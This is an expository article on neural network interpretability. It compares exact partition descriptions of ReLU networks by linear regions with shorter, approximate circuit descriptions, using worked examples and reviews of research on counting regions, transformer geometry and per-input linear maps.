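# Exactness versus intelligibility in partition and circuit descriptions of neural networks

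## What do partition and circuit descriptions say about a network?

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Training changes the adjustable numbers until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. A person who reads all of these numbers learns almost nothing about why the network produces the outputs it does. Interpretability researchers look for better descriptions, and two kinds have developed largely separately. A partition description divides the possible inputs into regions and gives one simple formula for each region. A circuit description names a small set of the network's internal parts and states what each part does.

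### Layers, activations and regions

Both kinds of description are easiest to explain on a feedforward ReLU network. In a feedforward network, numbers pass through a sequence of layers from input to output, with no loops. Each layer consists of units, often called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias. A formula of this kind is called an affine map. Its graph is a straight line if there is one input and a plane if there are two.

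The unit then applies the ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. A unit with a positive activation is on, and a unit with activation zero is off. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write a whole network with $d$ hidden layers (the layers between input and output) as

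$$f = T^{(d+1)} \circ \sigma \circ T^{(d)} \circ \cdots \circ \sigma \circ T^{(1)},$$

where each $T$ is an affine map and $\sigma$ applies the ReLU to every number in a layer. The last map has no ReLU after it.

Without the ReLUs, the whole network would collapse into a single affine map, because a composition of affine maps is affine. For any one input, each ReLU either lets its number through or replaces it with zero. The activation pattern records which units are on and which are off for that input, so a network with $N$ hidden units has a pattern of $N$ ones and zeros. All the inputs that share a pattern form a region, and on that region the network is a single affine map. A partition description lists every region, with the inequalities that mark its borders and the affine map that holds inside it. Some authors call the regions polytopes and the patterns spline codes.

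### One small network, described by its regions

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

On the input (5, 2) the first unit receives 3 and is on, the second receives −3 and is off, and the output is 3. On (2, 5) the units swap roles and the output is again 3. Two units allow four on/off patterns on paper. The pattern with both on never occurs, since $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ cannot both be positive, and the pattern with both off occurs only where $x_1 = x_2$. So the partition description has two lines:

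- where $x_1 > x_2$, the output is $x_1 - x_2$;
- where $x_1 < x_2$, the output is $x_2 - x_1$.

These are two half-planes with one affine map each. Definitions differ on whether the line between them is a region. Stargalla and colleagues' broadest definition counts it as a third region, with no area. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) uses strict inequalities, which leave such borders out of every region. Leaving out the line loses no information here, because both formulas give zero on it, as does the network.

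Other differences of definition matter more. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent meanings of "linear region" in the literature, two of which depend on the network's units and four only on the function it computes. Flipping one sign in the example gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which has the same activation patterns on the same two half-planes but computes $x_1 - x_2$ everywhere. This network has two regions by activation pattern but only one by function. Stargalla and colleagues also give a six-unit network that has seven regions by activation pattern, five of which have nonzero area, and computes only three different affine functions.

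Activation patterns are the natural choice for describing a network rather than its function. Hanin and Rolnick show that the regions these patterns define are always convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it, while pieces defined by the function alone may not be convex. They also show that for typical weights, the two definitions give similar numbers of regions.

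### The same network, described by its parts

A circuit description is built from features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. In a network that recognises images, a feature might be the presence of a curve at some angle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the essay that launched the circuits programme, hold that features correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in one layer, and the simplest case is a single unit. A single unit does not always pick out one feature, because some units respond to several unrelated things. They give the example of a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

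A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, or in the essay's terms a computational subgraph of the network. Many of the circuits that Olah and colleagues study have fewer than a dozen features. A circuit description also assigns a role to each part, and it normally covers only one behaviour of the network.

In the circuit description of the two-unit network, the first unit measures how far $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, the second measures how far $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$, and their sum is the distance between the two numbers, $|x_1 - x_2|$. *Zoom In* describes a much larger circuit with the same structure in InceptionV1, where one pathway detects left-facing dog heads, another detects right-facing ones, and later units respond to either. *Zoom In* calls this arrangement "unioning over cases".

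The word "distance" conveys that the formulas on the two half-planes mirror each other, which a reader of the region list has to notice unaided. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give a geometric picture of this, in which a layer folds its input space so that separate regions land on top of each other and later layers treat them alike. The two-unit network folds the plane along the diagonal, and (5, 2) lands on (2, 5).

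The standard way to test a part's stated role is ablation, in which the researcher replaces the part's activation and observes the output. The replacement can be zero, the part's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input. Suppose a researcher ablates the second unit while the network runs on (5, 2), where the unit is off and the correct output is 3.

| Replacement for the second unit's activation | Output on (5, 2) |
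|---|---|
| Zero | 3 |
| An average over some data set, say 1 | 4 |
| Its value on the input (2, 5), which is 3 | 6 |

Replacing the unit's value with zero correctly shows that the unit contributes nothing on this input. On (2, 5), the same replacement lowers the output from 3 to 0, as expected from the circuit description. The other two replacements change the output on an input where the unit was inactive. They instead test what happens when the unit carries a value that does not belong to the input. An ablation result therefore means little unless one knows which replacement value the researcher used.

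### What size and training change

Both descriptions of the two-unit network are short and exact, meaning that they match the network with zero error on every input in the stated domain, which here is the whole plane. Neither is better than the other, except perhaps as a matter of taste.

A network with twenty such pairs side by side takes two lists of twenty numbers and adds up the twenty distances. The circuit description barely grows, because it is the same pair of units repeated twenty times with a sum at the end. The partition description needs a separate entry for every combination of which number is larger in each of the twenty positions. That makes $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, regions of full dimension, each with its own affine map. The region list is now too long to read, but the circuit description is still exact. People often speak as if a network with an unreadable region list could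 not also have an exact circuit description.

The circuit description becomes inexact because training seldom produces weights of exactly 1 and −1. Suppose the first unit of the original network had come out as $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.02x_1 - 0.97x_2)$, with the second unit unchanged. The borders of the two units no longer coincide, and the two half-planes become four wedges, including a narrow one where both units are on and the output is $0.02x_1 + 0.03x_2$. A partition description with four entries is still exact. The circuit description's one sentence about distance is now slightly wrong, since on (5, 2) the network returns 3.16 instead of 3. Quoting the actual weights would correct it, but would also bring the description closer to a printout of the network.

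### Where the two approaches came from

The ReLU entered common use after *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Nair and Hinton, 2010) reported that it learned better features for recognising objects than the binary units it replaced. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), the same paper contains an early form of the partition view, because it noted that each unit divides the input space with a flat boundary and that each resulting region amounts to a separate linear model. Interest in counting regions is a little older, and *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) traces it to at least 2009.

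For most of the following decade, theorists counted regions to compare architectures. Montúfar and colleagues, for instance, used the number of regions to measure how flexible a network can be, and were not trying to explain a particular trained network. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) moved from counting regions to using them to explain networks in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. Their method, OpenBox, converts a network into an equivalent set of linear classifiers, one per region, and explains each decision by the input features that weigh most in that region's classifier. Black and colleagues later applied the idea to InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2, and remarked that most interpretability researchers, especially those working on language models, had hardly noticed it.

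The circuits programme began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, a paper by researchers then at OpenAI. According to the paper, most interpretability work sought simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. *Zoom In* proposed examining single units and even single weights instead, much as early microscopists examined cells. It described its claims as speculative. As a test, it proposed that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights. It also acknowledged that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about the whole model.

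### The argument in four premises

The two literatures together suggest an argument that runs as follows.

1. A partition description is exact.
2. A partition description of a network of realistic size has no short, readable form.
3. A circuit description is short and readable.
4. A circuit description is only approximately true.

If all four hold, no description of a large network can be both exact and intelligible. A description is intelligible to the extent that a person can follow it and use it to reason about the network without running it.

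OpenBox relies on partition descriptions being exact. Chu and colleagues require an exact interpretation to be mathematically equivalent to the network, and they add that analyzing hidden units does not guarantee this. Black and colleagues accept that regions give a complete account of the network's input-output map, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units, and they find regions "far more difficult to reason about than directions". Olah and colleagues write that one can read meaningful algorithms off the weights, but the circuit descriptions in the same essay are not exact. Their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves leaves out many smaller weights whose role they do not understand, and their hand-built replacement for the curve detectors only approximates the originals.

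Not all of these researchers would accept the whole argument. Chu and colleagues call a model interpretable if it states, in closed form, the features that decide its output. A partition description does that however long it is, so by their definition the second premise is no objection. The first two premises concern the whole network, while the third usually concerns one behaviour, so circuits are shorter partly because they cover less. A partition description is also short for a single input, since it needs only one pattern and one affine map. The two-unit network is a counterexample to the second and fourth premises if they are read as claims about all networks. They can therefore only be claims about the large trained networks that people use, and evidence about those networks has to settle them.

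If the premises hold, we need a criterion for judging which description is better, and there are three candidates. Faithfulness is how closely a description matches the network, either in its outputs alone (behavioural faithfulness) or in its internal steps as well (explanatory faithfulness). Description length is the number of bits needed to write the description in a fixed language. Predictive power is how well a person can use the description to predict what the network will do on a new input, or after a change to its weights, without running the network.

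## Why is a partition description exact, and where does exactness end?

A ReLU multiplies its input by either one or zero. Once we fix which of these each unit in a ReLU network uses, nothing nonlinear is left, and we can get the network's formula by matrix multiplication. This is why partition descriptions are exact. They stop being exact when a network contains a nonlinear part that does more than switch its input on or off.

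### Multiplying through the layers

Let $h^{(0)} = x$ be the input, and let $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ hold the weights and biases of layer $l$. The units of that layer receive $z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}$ and pass on $h^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(l)})$. Now fix an activation pattern. For each layer, let $D^{(l)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying by $D^{(l)}$ does to the layer exactly what the ReLU does, so

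$$h^{(l)} = D^{(l)}\left(W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right).$$

For a network with two hidden layers, substituting each layer into the next gives

$$f(x) = W^{(3)}D^{(2)}\left(W^{(2)}D^{(1)}\left(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}\right) + b^{(2)}\right) + b^{(3)} = Ax + b,$$

where

$$A = W^{(3)}D^{(2)}W^{(2)}D^{(1)}W^{(1)}, \qquad b = W^{(3)}D^{(2)}W^{(2)}D^{(1)}b^{(1)} + W^{(3)}D^{(2)}b^{(2)} + b^{(3)}.$$

Each further layer adds one more pair of factors. In the two-unit network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$, only the first unit is on at (5, 2), and

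$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the formula $x_1 - x_2$ from the region list.

The same algebra gives the region's borders. A first-layer unit is on when its $z$ is positive, which is a linear inequality in $x$. With the first layer's pattern fixed, every $z$ in the second layer is also an affine function of $x$, so the state of each second-layer unit gives another linear inequality, and so on through the network. A network with $N$ hidden units has $N$ such inequalities for each pattern. Each one confines $x$ to one side of a flat boundary, so the points that satisfy all of them form a convex polytope, which may be unbounded. Chu and colleagues prove this with $2N$ inequalities because they allow units with more than two linear pieces, and a middle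 piece is bounded at both ends.

The formula describes the network only on inputs that satisfy the inequalities. In the two-unit network, the formula for the pattern with both units on has $A = (0 \;\; 0)$ and gives an output of zero everywhere, but no input produces that pattern.

Depth makes the borders more complicated. Suppose a second hidden layer has one unit that adds the two activations of the two-unit network and subtracts 1, so that it is on when the distance exceeds 1. Its border consists of two parallel lines, $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 - x_1 = 1$. If the first unit has the slightly wrong weights 1.02 and −0.97 instead, the border becomes a single line with two bends. It follows $1.02x_1 - 0.97x_2 = 1$ as far as (20, 20), crosses to (19.4, 20.4) through the narrow wedge where both first-layer units are on, and continues along $x_2 - x_1 = 1$. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward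 ReLU Networks* (Huang, 2026) proves that, in general, a unit in a deeper layer can divide the input space along a surface made of flat pieces, which may change direction where it meets the border of a unit in an earlier layer. The regions are still convex, because the new border is flat within any one region of the earlier layers.

### Other networks with the same property

The derivation needs each unit to be affine on each of a few pieces, and the ReLU is only one way of meeting that condition. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, put the argument in general form with the max-affine spline, a function that takes the largest of several affine functions at each point:

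$$s(x) = \max_{r=1,\dots,R}\left(\alpha_r \cdot x + \beta_r\right).$$

The ReLU is the larger of $z$ and 0, and the absolute value is the larger of $z$ and $-z$. The leaky ReLU, which gives negative values a small slope instead of setting them to zero, is also a maximum of this kind. So is max-pooling, a step in image networks that keeps the largest activation in a group. Fitting an ordinary spline means choosing both the formulas and the regions where they apply, but a max-affine spline needs only the slopes $\alpha_r$ and the offsets $\beta_r$, because each formula applies wherever it gives the largest value.

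A layer is then a stack of max-affine splines with output $A[x]x + B[x]$, where the brackets mean that the matrix and the constant depend on the region containing $x$. A max-affine spline is always convex. A network that composes several layers of them may not be convex, but it is still affine on each region. Balestriero and Baraniuk derive the formulas for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, and for residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. Convolution and addition are affine, so these networks are also affine on each region.

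Each row of $A[x]$ can be read as a template for one class. To score a class, the network multiplies the image by the template pixel by pixel, sums the products and adds a constant. Unlike an ordinary linear classifier, the network uses different templates in different regions. The theory is only approximate for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, which are smooth S-shaped units. It remains in use, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reviews it in an appendix.

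### Explaining one decision

OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, carries out the derivation for one input at a time. A single run of the network gives the activation pattern, and a few matrix products give $A$, $b$ and the inequalities. OpenBox then drops the inequalities that the others already imply. It reports the row of $A$ for each class as that class's feature weights, and uses the coefficients of the remaining inequalities to explain why the input lies in that region. These classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and is not affine. But the softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the border between two classes inside a region is still flat.

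The 2018 experiments used small image networks with ten hidden units, one to distinguish ankle boots from bags and another to distinguish coats from pullovers. Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input. On 600 test images from each task, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions, as it must. LIME's predictions differed from the network's, with large differences for coats and pullovers, and some of its predicted probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Setting the pixels that OpenBox weighted most heavily to zero also changed the network's output more than doing the same with LIME's.

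OpenBox gave about half of the images exactly the same explanation as their nearest neighbour. For the rest, the neighbour could lie in a different region with a different formula, so an exact explanation can change abruptly between similar images. In a version of the coat network with non-negative, sparse weights, a single region held more than 98% of the training images, so the network was very nearly a linear classifier on that data.

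OpenBox lists only the regions that contain training images, and it computes a new entry when a later input falls outside them. Every entry is exact, but a statement about all inputs would also have to cover the regions not yet listed.

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the same inequalities to explain why a network did not choose some other output. They focus on control policies, which are networks that choose the actions of an autonomous system. They object that most existing explanations describe a simplified copy of the policy, which may not behave like the original.

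To explain why the network chose an action, the algorithm takes the region's inequalities, adds the conditions under which that action outscores the others, and removes any that are redundant. To explain why the network did not choose another action, it first checks whether that action could win anywhere in the same region. If it could, the explanation is the inequality between the two scores. Otherwise, the algorithm flips one entry of the activation pattern at a time, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where the other action wins. The explanation is then the set of inequalities that separate the two regions.

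"Nearest" in this search means the fewest flipped units, which is not always the smallest change to the input. A smaller change might lead to the other action through a region with more flipped units. The search can also take up to $2^n$ steps in a network with $n$ units, although Woods and colleagues expect it to stop early in practice. They present the algorithms without measurements or user tests, and concede that the resulting explanations are arguably not very satisfying. Their method handles only fully connected layers with ReLUs. They leave convolutional networks to future work, though the spline theory already covers the mathematics.

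### What a language model adds

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token, which is a word or part of a word, as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block much like the networks described so far. The derivation does not hold for several of these parts.

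The units in large language models are usually smooth. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, lists GELU units in Gemma 3, Swish units in Qwen 3 and SwiGLU units in Llama 3. GELU and Swish look like a ReLU with its corner rounded off. Swish is $z/(1+e^{-z})$, and its slope varies on every interval, however short, so no affine formula matches it exactly on any interval. SwiGLU multiplies the Swish of one linear function of the input by a second linear function, and this multiplication is another source of curvature.

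Attention multiplies activations together too. It computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are each linear functions of the token vectors and $d_k$ is a fixed size. The softmax turns the products of $Q$ and $K$ into weights, which then multiply $V$. Even without the softmax, the result would be a cubic function of the input.

Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size. RMSNorm, a common version, divides by the square root of the average squared entry, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) give the same output. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, keeps the partition description exact because it divides by fixed numbers after training.

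Replacing a language model's smooth units with ReLUs would therefore not be enough to give it an exact partition description. Black and colleagues claim a "mathematically correct description" for deep ReLU networks and suggest "soft" polytopes for GELU and Swish. GPT-2 has GELU units, so their work on it lacks OpenBox's guarantee.

### A transformer with one token

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, try to recover as much of the partition view as possible for transformers. They start with the last layer, which takes a final vector $h$ and gives each token $j$ in the vocabulary a score $W_j \cdot h + b_j$. The vectors for which a given token scores highest form a cell, and the cells form a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. Each cell in such a diagram has a centre $c_j$ and a weight $\nu_j$, and a point belongs to the cell with the smallest value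 of $\|h - c_j\|^2 - \nu_j$. With $c_j = \tfrac{1}{2}W_j$ and $\nu_j = b_j + \tfrac{1}{4}\|W_j\|^2$, that value equals $\|h\|^2$ minus the token's score, so it is smallest for the token with the highest score. This partition is exact for any model whose last layer is affine, but it covers only the vectors that reach that layer and doesn't describe how the model computes them from a prompt.

For the layers below, Ma and Wolfinger prove a theorem about a transformer that has piecewise-linear units and receives a single token. With only one token, the attention weight is always 1, so the attention block reduces to the linear map $x + xW^VW^O$. Each feed-forward block is piecewise affine, and remains so when its input is added to its output. The whole model is a composition of these blocks, so it divides its input space into regions and applies a single affine map in each.

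The model in the theorem has no normalisation. Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that RMSNorm is not affine, but they argue that it only rescales each vector and leaves it in the region that earlier computations gave it. This is true of the borders drawn so far, but later borders bend. Consider a feed-forward block without biases that reads a normalised vector of length $d$ and adds its output to the original vector $h$. As long as its units keep their states, it returns $h + \sqrt{d}\,Bh/\|h\|$ for some fixed matrix $B$. A unit in the next layer with weights $w$ then switches where

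$$w \cdot h + \sqrt{d}\,\frac{w \cdot Bh}{\|h\|} = 0,$$

which is in general a curved surface. The regions of the theorem are therefore not those of a single-token model with RMSNorm, even if its units are ReLUs.

For smooth units, Ma and Wolfinger replace each activation function with a small ReLU network that approximates it. ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy on a bounded range, so some replacement keeps the model's output within a chosen error $\epsilon$ on every item in a given data set. They call the resulting regions $\epsilon$-effective. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the replacement also preserves the model's classification of every item.

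These regions belong to the replacement. The original model does not determine them, because another approximation of the same quality would have different regions. The error bound also covers only the data set, so it may not cover an unusual prompt, where an exact description would be most useful.

For inputs with several tokens, Ma and Wolfinger split the attention output at each position into the linear term that would remain if the token attended only to itself and a displacement that carries the vector from one region to another. The split loses no information, but the displacement depends on all the visible tokens through the softmax, and no finite list of affine maps can reproduce it.

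Ma and Wolfinger's Geometric Lens decodes the vectors in the middle of a model. It sends a vector through the remaining layers while forcing the token to attend only to itself, and takes the top-ranked output token as the vector's meaning. For the main test, they built 100 prompts for each of Paris, London and Berlin. A typical prompt describes a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks which city the Louvre is in. The models usually answered with one of the two irrelevant cities. Ma and Wolfinger then decoded the vector at layer 20 and counted how often the correct city ranked first.

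Ma and Wolfinger ran this on Phi-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Geometric Lens recovered the correct city for between 6% and 61% of the prompts, depending on the model and the city. They compared it with the Logit Lens, which applies the last layer directly to the middle vector, and with Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a different prompt. The Geometric Lens beat both in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and city and tied with Patchscopes in the other. They chose layer 20 because the Geometric Lens tended to give factually correct tokens around that layer, so the choice may have favoured it.

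The test is evidence that the lens is a useful decoder, but not evidence for the regions. The lens runs the model's own smooth units and never uses the ReLU replacement, so the scores would be the same whatever regions the replacement had.

### Linear maps that hold at one input

Golden takes a different route and gives up regions altogether. He runs a language model on one prompt and records the values of the terms that make it nonlinear, namely the divisors in the normalisation layers, the attention weights and the nonlinear factor in each unit. He then treats these values as constants. What remains is linear in the token vectors $x_0, \dots, x_k$, and the model's output vector on that prompt is

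$$y^* = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i^{+}(x^*)\, x_i^*,$$

with one matrix $J_i^{+}$ for each token. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. (The ordinary Jacobian is the table of a function's slopes with respect to each input.) In the reported comparisons on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the relative error was about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. These are numerical errors, since the identity itself is exact. Golden applied the method to models as large as a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B.

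Golden states that the map does not work for nearby inputs, although the paper's title could suggest that it does. Squaring a number shows why. If we write $x^2$ as $x \cdot x$ and freeze the first factor at $x = 3$, we get $3x$, which correctly gives 9 at 3. At 3.1 it gives 9.3, while the true value is 9.61. The tangent line at 3, $6x - 9$, gives 9.6. The frozen formula is less accurate because it has only half the right slope. In a ReLU network, the frozen quantities are instead the ones and zeros in $D^{(l)}$. These stay constant throughout the region, so the frozen map has the correct slope and works for every input there.

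Matching an output at one input is also a weak requirement. For any non-zero input vector $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^{\top}/\|x\|^2$ maps $x$ to $y$, and we can write it down without looking inside a network. Golden's matrices are more interesting because the frozen values come from the model's computation. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions account for most of each matrix, and some of the main ones decode to plausible next words such as "most". But the matrices do not predict what the model would do if the prompt named a different place. That requires running the model again and computing new matrices, each with more than nine million entries in Llama 3.2 3B.

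### Which networks have an exact description

Rounding aside, the cases sort as follows.

| Network | Description | Where it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, convolutional or residual network with ReLUs, leaky ReLUs or max-pooling | Regions, each with an affine map | On every input |
| Transformer with one token, piecewise-linear units and no normalisation | Regions, each with an affine map | On every input |
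| Language model with attention, normalisation and smooth units | Linear map with frozen values | At the one input where the values come from |
| The same language model | Soft or $\epsilon$-effective regions | Nowhere, except by coincidence |

A partition description is therefore provably exact for the first two kinds of network. No finite list of affine maps matches the whole of a language model like those Golden studied, so a partition description of such a model is an approximation, as a circuit description usually is. Parts of the model can still have exact partitions. The last layer has one, and a feed-forward block with ReLUs would too if we took the vectors entering it as the domain.

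## Can the full list of regions be compressed without loss?

A ReLU network's partition description matches the network on every input, but the list of regions may be far too long to write down. People sometimes call such a list incompressible, which can mean three things. The first is that the list is exponentially long when written out, which is often true. The second is that nothing much shorter generates the list, which is false because the network's weights are much shorter and generate it. The third is that no readable exact description is shorter than the weights, which nobody has proved or refuted for most trained networks.

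### The longest possible lists

A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, but geometry can rule many of them out. With one hidden layer, each unit's border is a flat cut through the input space. Three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so three units with two inputs produce at most seven of the eight patterns. In general, $n_1$ units with $n_0$ inputs give at most

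$$\sum_{j=0}^{n_0}\binom{n_1}{j}$$

regions, and they reach this number unless some borders line up in a special way, for instance by running parallel.

More layers can raise the maximum. Montúfar and colleagues proved that if a network has $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, none narrower than the input, then some choice of weights gives it at least

$$\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left\lfloor \frac{n_l}{n_0}\right\rfloor^{n_0}\right)\sum_{j=0}^{n_0}\binom{n_L}{j}$$

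regions. The proof uses folding. Take two inputs and five layers of ten units. The first layer assigns five units to each input and folds each axis into five strips, so that 25 squares of the plane land on the same square. The next three layers do the same again. The last layer cuts the folded square into $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$ pieces, and unfolding copies these cuts into all $25^4$ squares. That makes 21,875,000 regions. Fifty units in a single layer could produce at most 1,276.

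These weights are chosen to fold perfectly, but Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to them leaves at least as many regions, because every region has some volume. Random weights therefore have a nonzero, though possibly very small, probability of producing a network with a huge number of regions.

### Typical lists, and the effect of input dimension

Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a network has on average when its weights and biases are random. For a network with $N$ units and $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs, they proved that the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume, in any large enough cube, is at most

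$$\frac{(TN)^{n_{\text{in}}}}{n_{\text{in}}!} \quad\text{if } N \ge n_{\text{in}}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^N \quad\text{if } N \le n_{\text{in}}.$$

The constant $T$ depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how tightly the biases cluster. The formula does not include depth. They argue informally that the total over the whole input space is about $N^{n_{\text{in}}}/n_{\text{in}}!$. With two inputs and fifty units, this gives 1,250 regions, whereas folding can reach 21,875,000.

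A large region count requires single units to switch on and off many times as the input moves. The number entering such a unit must cross zero repeatedly, which takes either very steep slopes or slopes carefully coordinated with the bias. Random weights seldom produce such slopes, and training does not seem to either. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The counts began near $N^2/2$, fell slightly and then recovered. They also stayed close to their starting values when the networks had to memorise random data.

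But the planes have only two dimensions, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels. With 1,000 units and 784 inputs, $N^{n_{\text{in}}}/n_{\text{in}}!$ is about $10^{421}$, which is more than the $10^{301}$ patterns that 1,000 units can form. The average-case result therefore shows that lists are short for networks with few inputs, but it is not useful for image classifiers of ordinary size.

Suppose a network has 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 units whose weight vectors are linearly independent, as they will be unless training produces an exact coincidence. Then for any choice of 100 pre-activation values, some input produces them, so every pattern of active and inactive units occurs. The network therefore has $2^{100}$ regions, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. This count covers the whole input space. Real images may reach fewer regions because their pixel values lie in a fixed range.

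So these lists are long mainly because of the number of inputs. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, even found that when there are at least as many inputs as hidden units, a single wide layer has a higher maximum number of regions than the same units split into several equal layers.

### Exact counts in small networks

Serra and colleagues also gave the first method for counting the regions of a given network exactly. They turn the network into a set of linear constraints with an on/off variable for each unit, and a solver lists every combination of on/off values that some input can produce. They applied this to MNIST networks with 22 hidden units in two layers, using ten trained networks for each split of the units between the layers.

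Twenty-two units can form at most 4,194,304 patterns, but the number they can reach depends heavily on how they are divided between layers. Serra and colleagues prove an upper bound that accounts for the layer widths. For an input as large as an MNIST image, it gives the following limits.

| Units in first layer | Units in second layer | Most regions the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 23 |
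| 11 | 11 | 2,449,868 |
| 21 | 1 | 4,194,303 |

A first layer with one unit reduces the whole image to a single number, and 21 later units can cut a line into at most 22 intervals. There is one more region, where the first unit is off. Serra and colleagues report that the exact counts in trained networks varied with layer widths in much the same way as the bound.

These figures measure different things. Montúfar and colleagues count linear regions, which are connected pieces on which the function is affine, while Hanin and Rolnick count activation regions. Serra and colleagues' solver counts activation patterns. A network always has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, since neighbouring activation regions may compute the same affine function. The lower bound from folding therefore also holds for activation regions, and Hanin and Rolnick's upper bound also holds for linear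 regions. An exact count of patterns gives only an upper bound on the number of linear regions.

Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, wrote out the lists of regions. Their algorithm goes through the layers, adds the inequalities for each possible on/off combination of units, and drops a branch as soon as its inequalities contradict each other. They ran it on 1,100 randomly generated networks with inputs between 0 and 1. The largest list, from a network with five hidden layers of ten units, had 1,852 regions. Networks with fifty units arranged in ten layers of five had at most 228.

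1,852 regions is far fewer than $2^{50}$, but listing them still takes many more numbers than the network has parameters. A network of that shape with ten inputs has 561 weights and biases, while the affine maps for 1,852 regions take 20,372 numbers, not counting the borders. Preto and Finger consider the region list more interpretable than the usual graph of units, but they expect it to scale badly to networks of practical size, because the number of regions rose steeply as they widened the layers. Their networks were untrained, so the counts are not evidence about the effect of training.

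### Why counting is hard

Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region. This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and no known method does that in time that grows only polynomially with the formula's size.

With two hidden layers, even telling whether a network has more than one region becomes hard, if we define regions by the function the network computes. The proof turns a logical formula with $n$ true/false variables into a network with $n$ inputs. One part of the network is zero at the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 and negative everywhere else. Another part subtracts a penalty for each clause of the formula that a point violates. A final ReLU removes everything negative, so the output is positive only close to assignments that satisfy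 the formula. If there are none, the network returns zero everywhere and has a single region, so checking for a second region is as hard as checking whether the formula has a solution.

Approximate counting is also hard with two hidden layers, and Stargalla and colleagues prove a stronger version for three. They use the third layer to make each satisfying assignment of a formula with $n$ variables add exactly $2^n$ linear regions. With 20 variables, the network has one region if the formula has no solution and at least 1,048,577 if it has any. Even a very rough estimate would be enough to tell these cases apart, so no fast algorithm can guarantee such an estimate unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

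These theorems concern the time needed to find a short description, not how short the description can be. A network built from an unsatisfiable formula has a very short exact description, "the output is zero", but no known method can reliably discover this quickly. Checking a proposed description can be just as hard. Stargalla and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems where a false claim has a short refutation (here, an input on which the two networks differ). A failed search for a shorter exact description is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

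They are also worst-case results about networks built from logical formulas. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that counting may be faster for networks trained in the ordinary way, given Hanin and Rolnick's evidence that such networks have fewer regions.

### The weights as a compressed list

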